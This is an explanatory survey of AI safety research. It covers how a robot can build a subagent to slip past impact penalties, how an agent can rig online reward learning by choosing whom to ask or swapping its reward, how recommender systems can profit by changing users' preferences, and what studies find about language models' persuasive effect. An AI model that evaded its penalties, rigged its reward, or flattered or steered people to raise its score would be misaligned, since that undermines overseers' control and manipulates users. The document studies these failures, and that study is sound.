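Attainable utility preservation limits what the agent could do, but the agent might get something else to act for it. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives an example in which a robot is near parts for a second robot. The first robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button.

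With a stepwise baseline, the plan is as follows:

1. The robot assembles the helper without changing its own distance from the red button, so it pays nothing.
2. It programs the helper to wait two turns and then do whatever the robot wants done. The wait ensures that the helper can't yet affect the robot's route to the red button.
3. It switches the helper on and does nothing from then on. Doing nothing always matches the stepwise baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

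The inaction baseline has a similar loophole. The robot starts eight moves from the red button and is penalized for getting closer to it, so it has to take a 28-move detour to reach the blue button. A helper can go straight to the blue button in nine moves, because the penalty counts only the robot's own ability to reach the red one. The helper must not take orders from the robot, because if the robot could send it to the red button, the robot's measured ability would rise.

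Simulating ahead partly fixes the problem. An early version of the argument had the helper behave well only in the simulated future, but a reader pointed out a flaw. If the simulation assumes the robot does nothing, and the robot really does nothing, the helper can't tell the simulation from reality and must keep to some restrictions. The argument is also weaker against penalties for losing abilities than against penalties for gaining them, so it affects relative reachability less than attainable utility preservation.

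Other replies proposed changing the measure. Dropping the comparison with inaction would give the robot a reason to stop people nearby from becoming good at the measured goals. Measuring the robot's ability to earn its own task reward would penalize some of the limits it places on itself, but once a helper exists, doing nothing still incurs no penalty under a stepwise baseline. The argument comes from an example worked by hand, so it shows that the loophole exists but not that a trained agent would find it.

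### Choosing whom to ask

In the examples so far, the designer wrote the task reward in advance. An agent can also learn its reward from people while it acts, and then its actions can affect which reward it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines which reward the child will pursue. Being a banker earns 10 points under the banker reward, and being a doctor earns 1 point under the doctor reward.

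A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. In symbols, there must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that links each possible world μ to a reward R, so that

P(R | what the agent has seen) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | what the agent has seen).

A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever it does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse can fail. The same question to a parent can fall into any of three categories:

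| What the child knows about the parents | The learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the middle row, both parents offer even odds, so the child can't favour banking by choosing between them. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice between them still decides the career. Such a process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program is rewarded for a white win or a black win, and the program plays the side it is rewarded for. If it can then reverse the reward without changing sides, each colour is still equally likely to be rewarded, but the program now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

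A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a certain loss. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point under either reward:

| Whom the child asks | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the parent's answer also determines which column applies, so the child compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

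Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its rewards would make the best policy accept a sure loss of this kind. Such a relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages. An unriggable process therefore never leads to a sure loss, but a riggable process doesn't always cause one with the rewards it actually has. For example, without the 1-point deduction, the child's choice would still be riggable but would cause no sure loss. The result assumes finite sets of actions and observations, an episode of fixed length, and an agent that knows the relevant probabilities and maximises its expected score under whichever reward it ends up learning.

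The researchers also trained agents in a small grid with money in one direction, a stethoscope in the other and a parent on either side. They treated the mother's answer as correct and deducted 0.1 points per move.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Its true score | Score with the counterfactual fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
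| Both "doctor" | Avoided asking and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The fix bases the reward on what the agent would have learned under a default policy, which here is going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a message in an envelope that specifies the reward. An agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can replace the message with its own. Replacing it doesn't help if the agent is told to maximise the reward that would have been there if nobody had switched it on.

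This is the same idea as scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees, and like side-effect penalties, it relies on a default outcome. It also makes correction harder, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who rule out rigging therefore have to decide a great deal in advance.

### When the agent changes what people want

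The parents' opinions didn't depend on what the child did, but people who use an AI system for months may come to want different things because of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the system. The designer then has to decide which version of the person's reward function to use to score the system.

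In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and would score showing them at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a believer and scores showing them at +100. If showing nothing scores 0, five steps of conspiracy theories score as follows:

| Whose preferences count | Score for showing them at all five steps |
|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −500 |
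| Bob's preferences at each step | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 |
| Bob's final preferences | 500 |

Scoring by current preferences rewards the system for converting Bob if it has at least three steps to recover the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time do something close to this. Scoring by final preferences is worse, because it rewards converting him even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training language models on people's judgments of finished responses, which can reward flattery or hiding information if the reader approves of the result.

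Initial preferences seem safer here only because Bob started as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the best policy would keep him one, and would convert him again if he lost interest. Initial preferences can also reward a change the person comes to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then scores every step at −10.

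Making the system more short-sighted helps prevent it from converting Bob when reward is based on his current preferences, since one or two steps are too few for it to gain from doing so. But it makes the clickbait problem worse, because clickbait brings reward immediately and the user's disappointment comes later.

Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways of scoring, and each gave a bad result in at least one example. One uses the preferences a person would have had without the system, but it gives no credit for helping anyone develop better ones and can still push Derek into poetry. Another allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as good as doing nothing. This protects Bob but leaves the system with nothing to do. The examples are simple and assume that everyone's preferences are known, and having to learn them in practice would make the problem harder.

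### Measured effects on opinions

People change their views after talking to language models, though the size of the change varies widely. *The persuasive power of large language models (2026)* measured attitudes before and after a conversation. After adjustment for other variables, the change was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 1.2 percent of the variation that the other effects left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.012). Whether people thought the model was American or foreign made no detectable difference.

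A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of a change came from the model, since people may also change their views because they have thought about the subject. A control group helps. In a 2024 experiment with about 2,200 Americans, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect persisted two months later. People in the control group, who discussed something unrelated, changed much less.

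Models can influence people's opinions as well as their wording. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their text and in a survey afterwards.

Newer experiments are larger and test more specific questions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* assigned about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India to no AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, or a model without that instruction. It recorded whether they committed money as well as whether they changed their minds. *DeliberationBench (2026)* compares the changes that six models cause with those seen when citizens discuss the same policies in organised deliberations. Researchers can therefore compare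 a model's influence with an acceptable kind of influence, not only with no influence. Pooling such results is still difficult. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* found only seven studies that met its criteria, and they measured persuasion in different ways.

None of this shows that models are trained to change opinions. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. A scoring rule creates an incentive to influence only if every policy that is best under that rule influences people. A model can therefore influence its users even if its training gave it no incentive to. Training can also create an incentive that the model hasn't yet learned to act on.

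Even this definition of an incentive is broader than steering. A tutor rewarded for its pupils' exam results will change what they think about mathematics, and may well change how much they enjoy it, but the exam's answer key stays the same. In steering, the change in people raises the score by altering the standard, as when a newly converted Bob rates the conspiracy theories he is shown. Persuasion experiments can't detect this, because they measure people and not the reward. To detect it, researchers would have to train similar models on different rewards, for example ratings from users the model has talked to and ratings from people it has never met, and see whether the first kind makes a model more persuasive.
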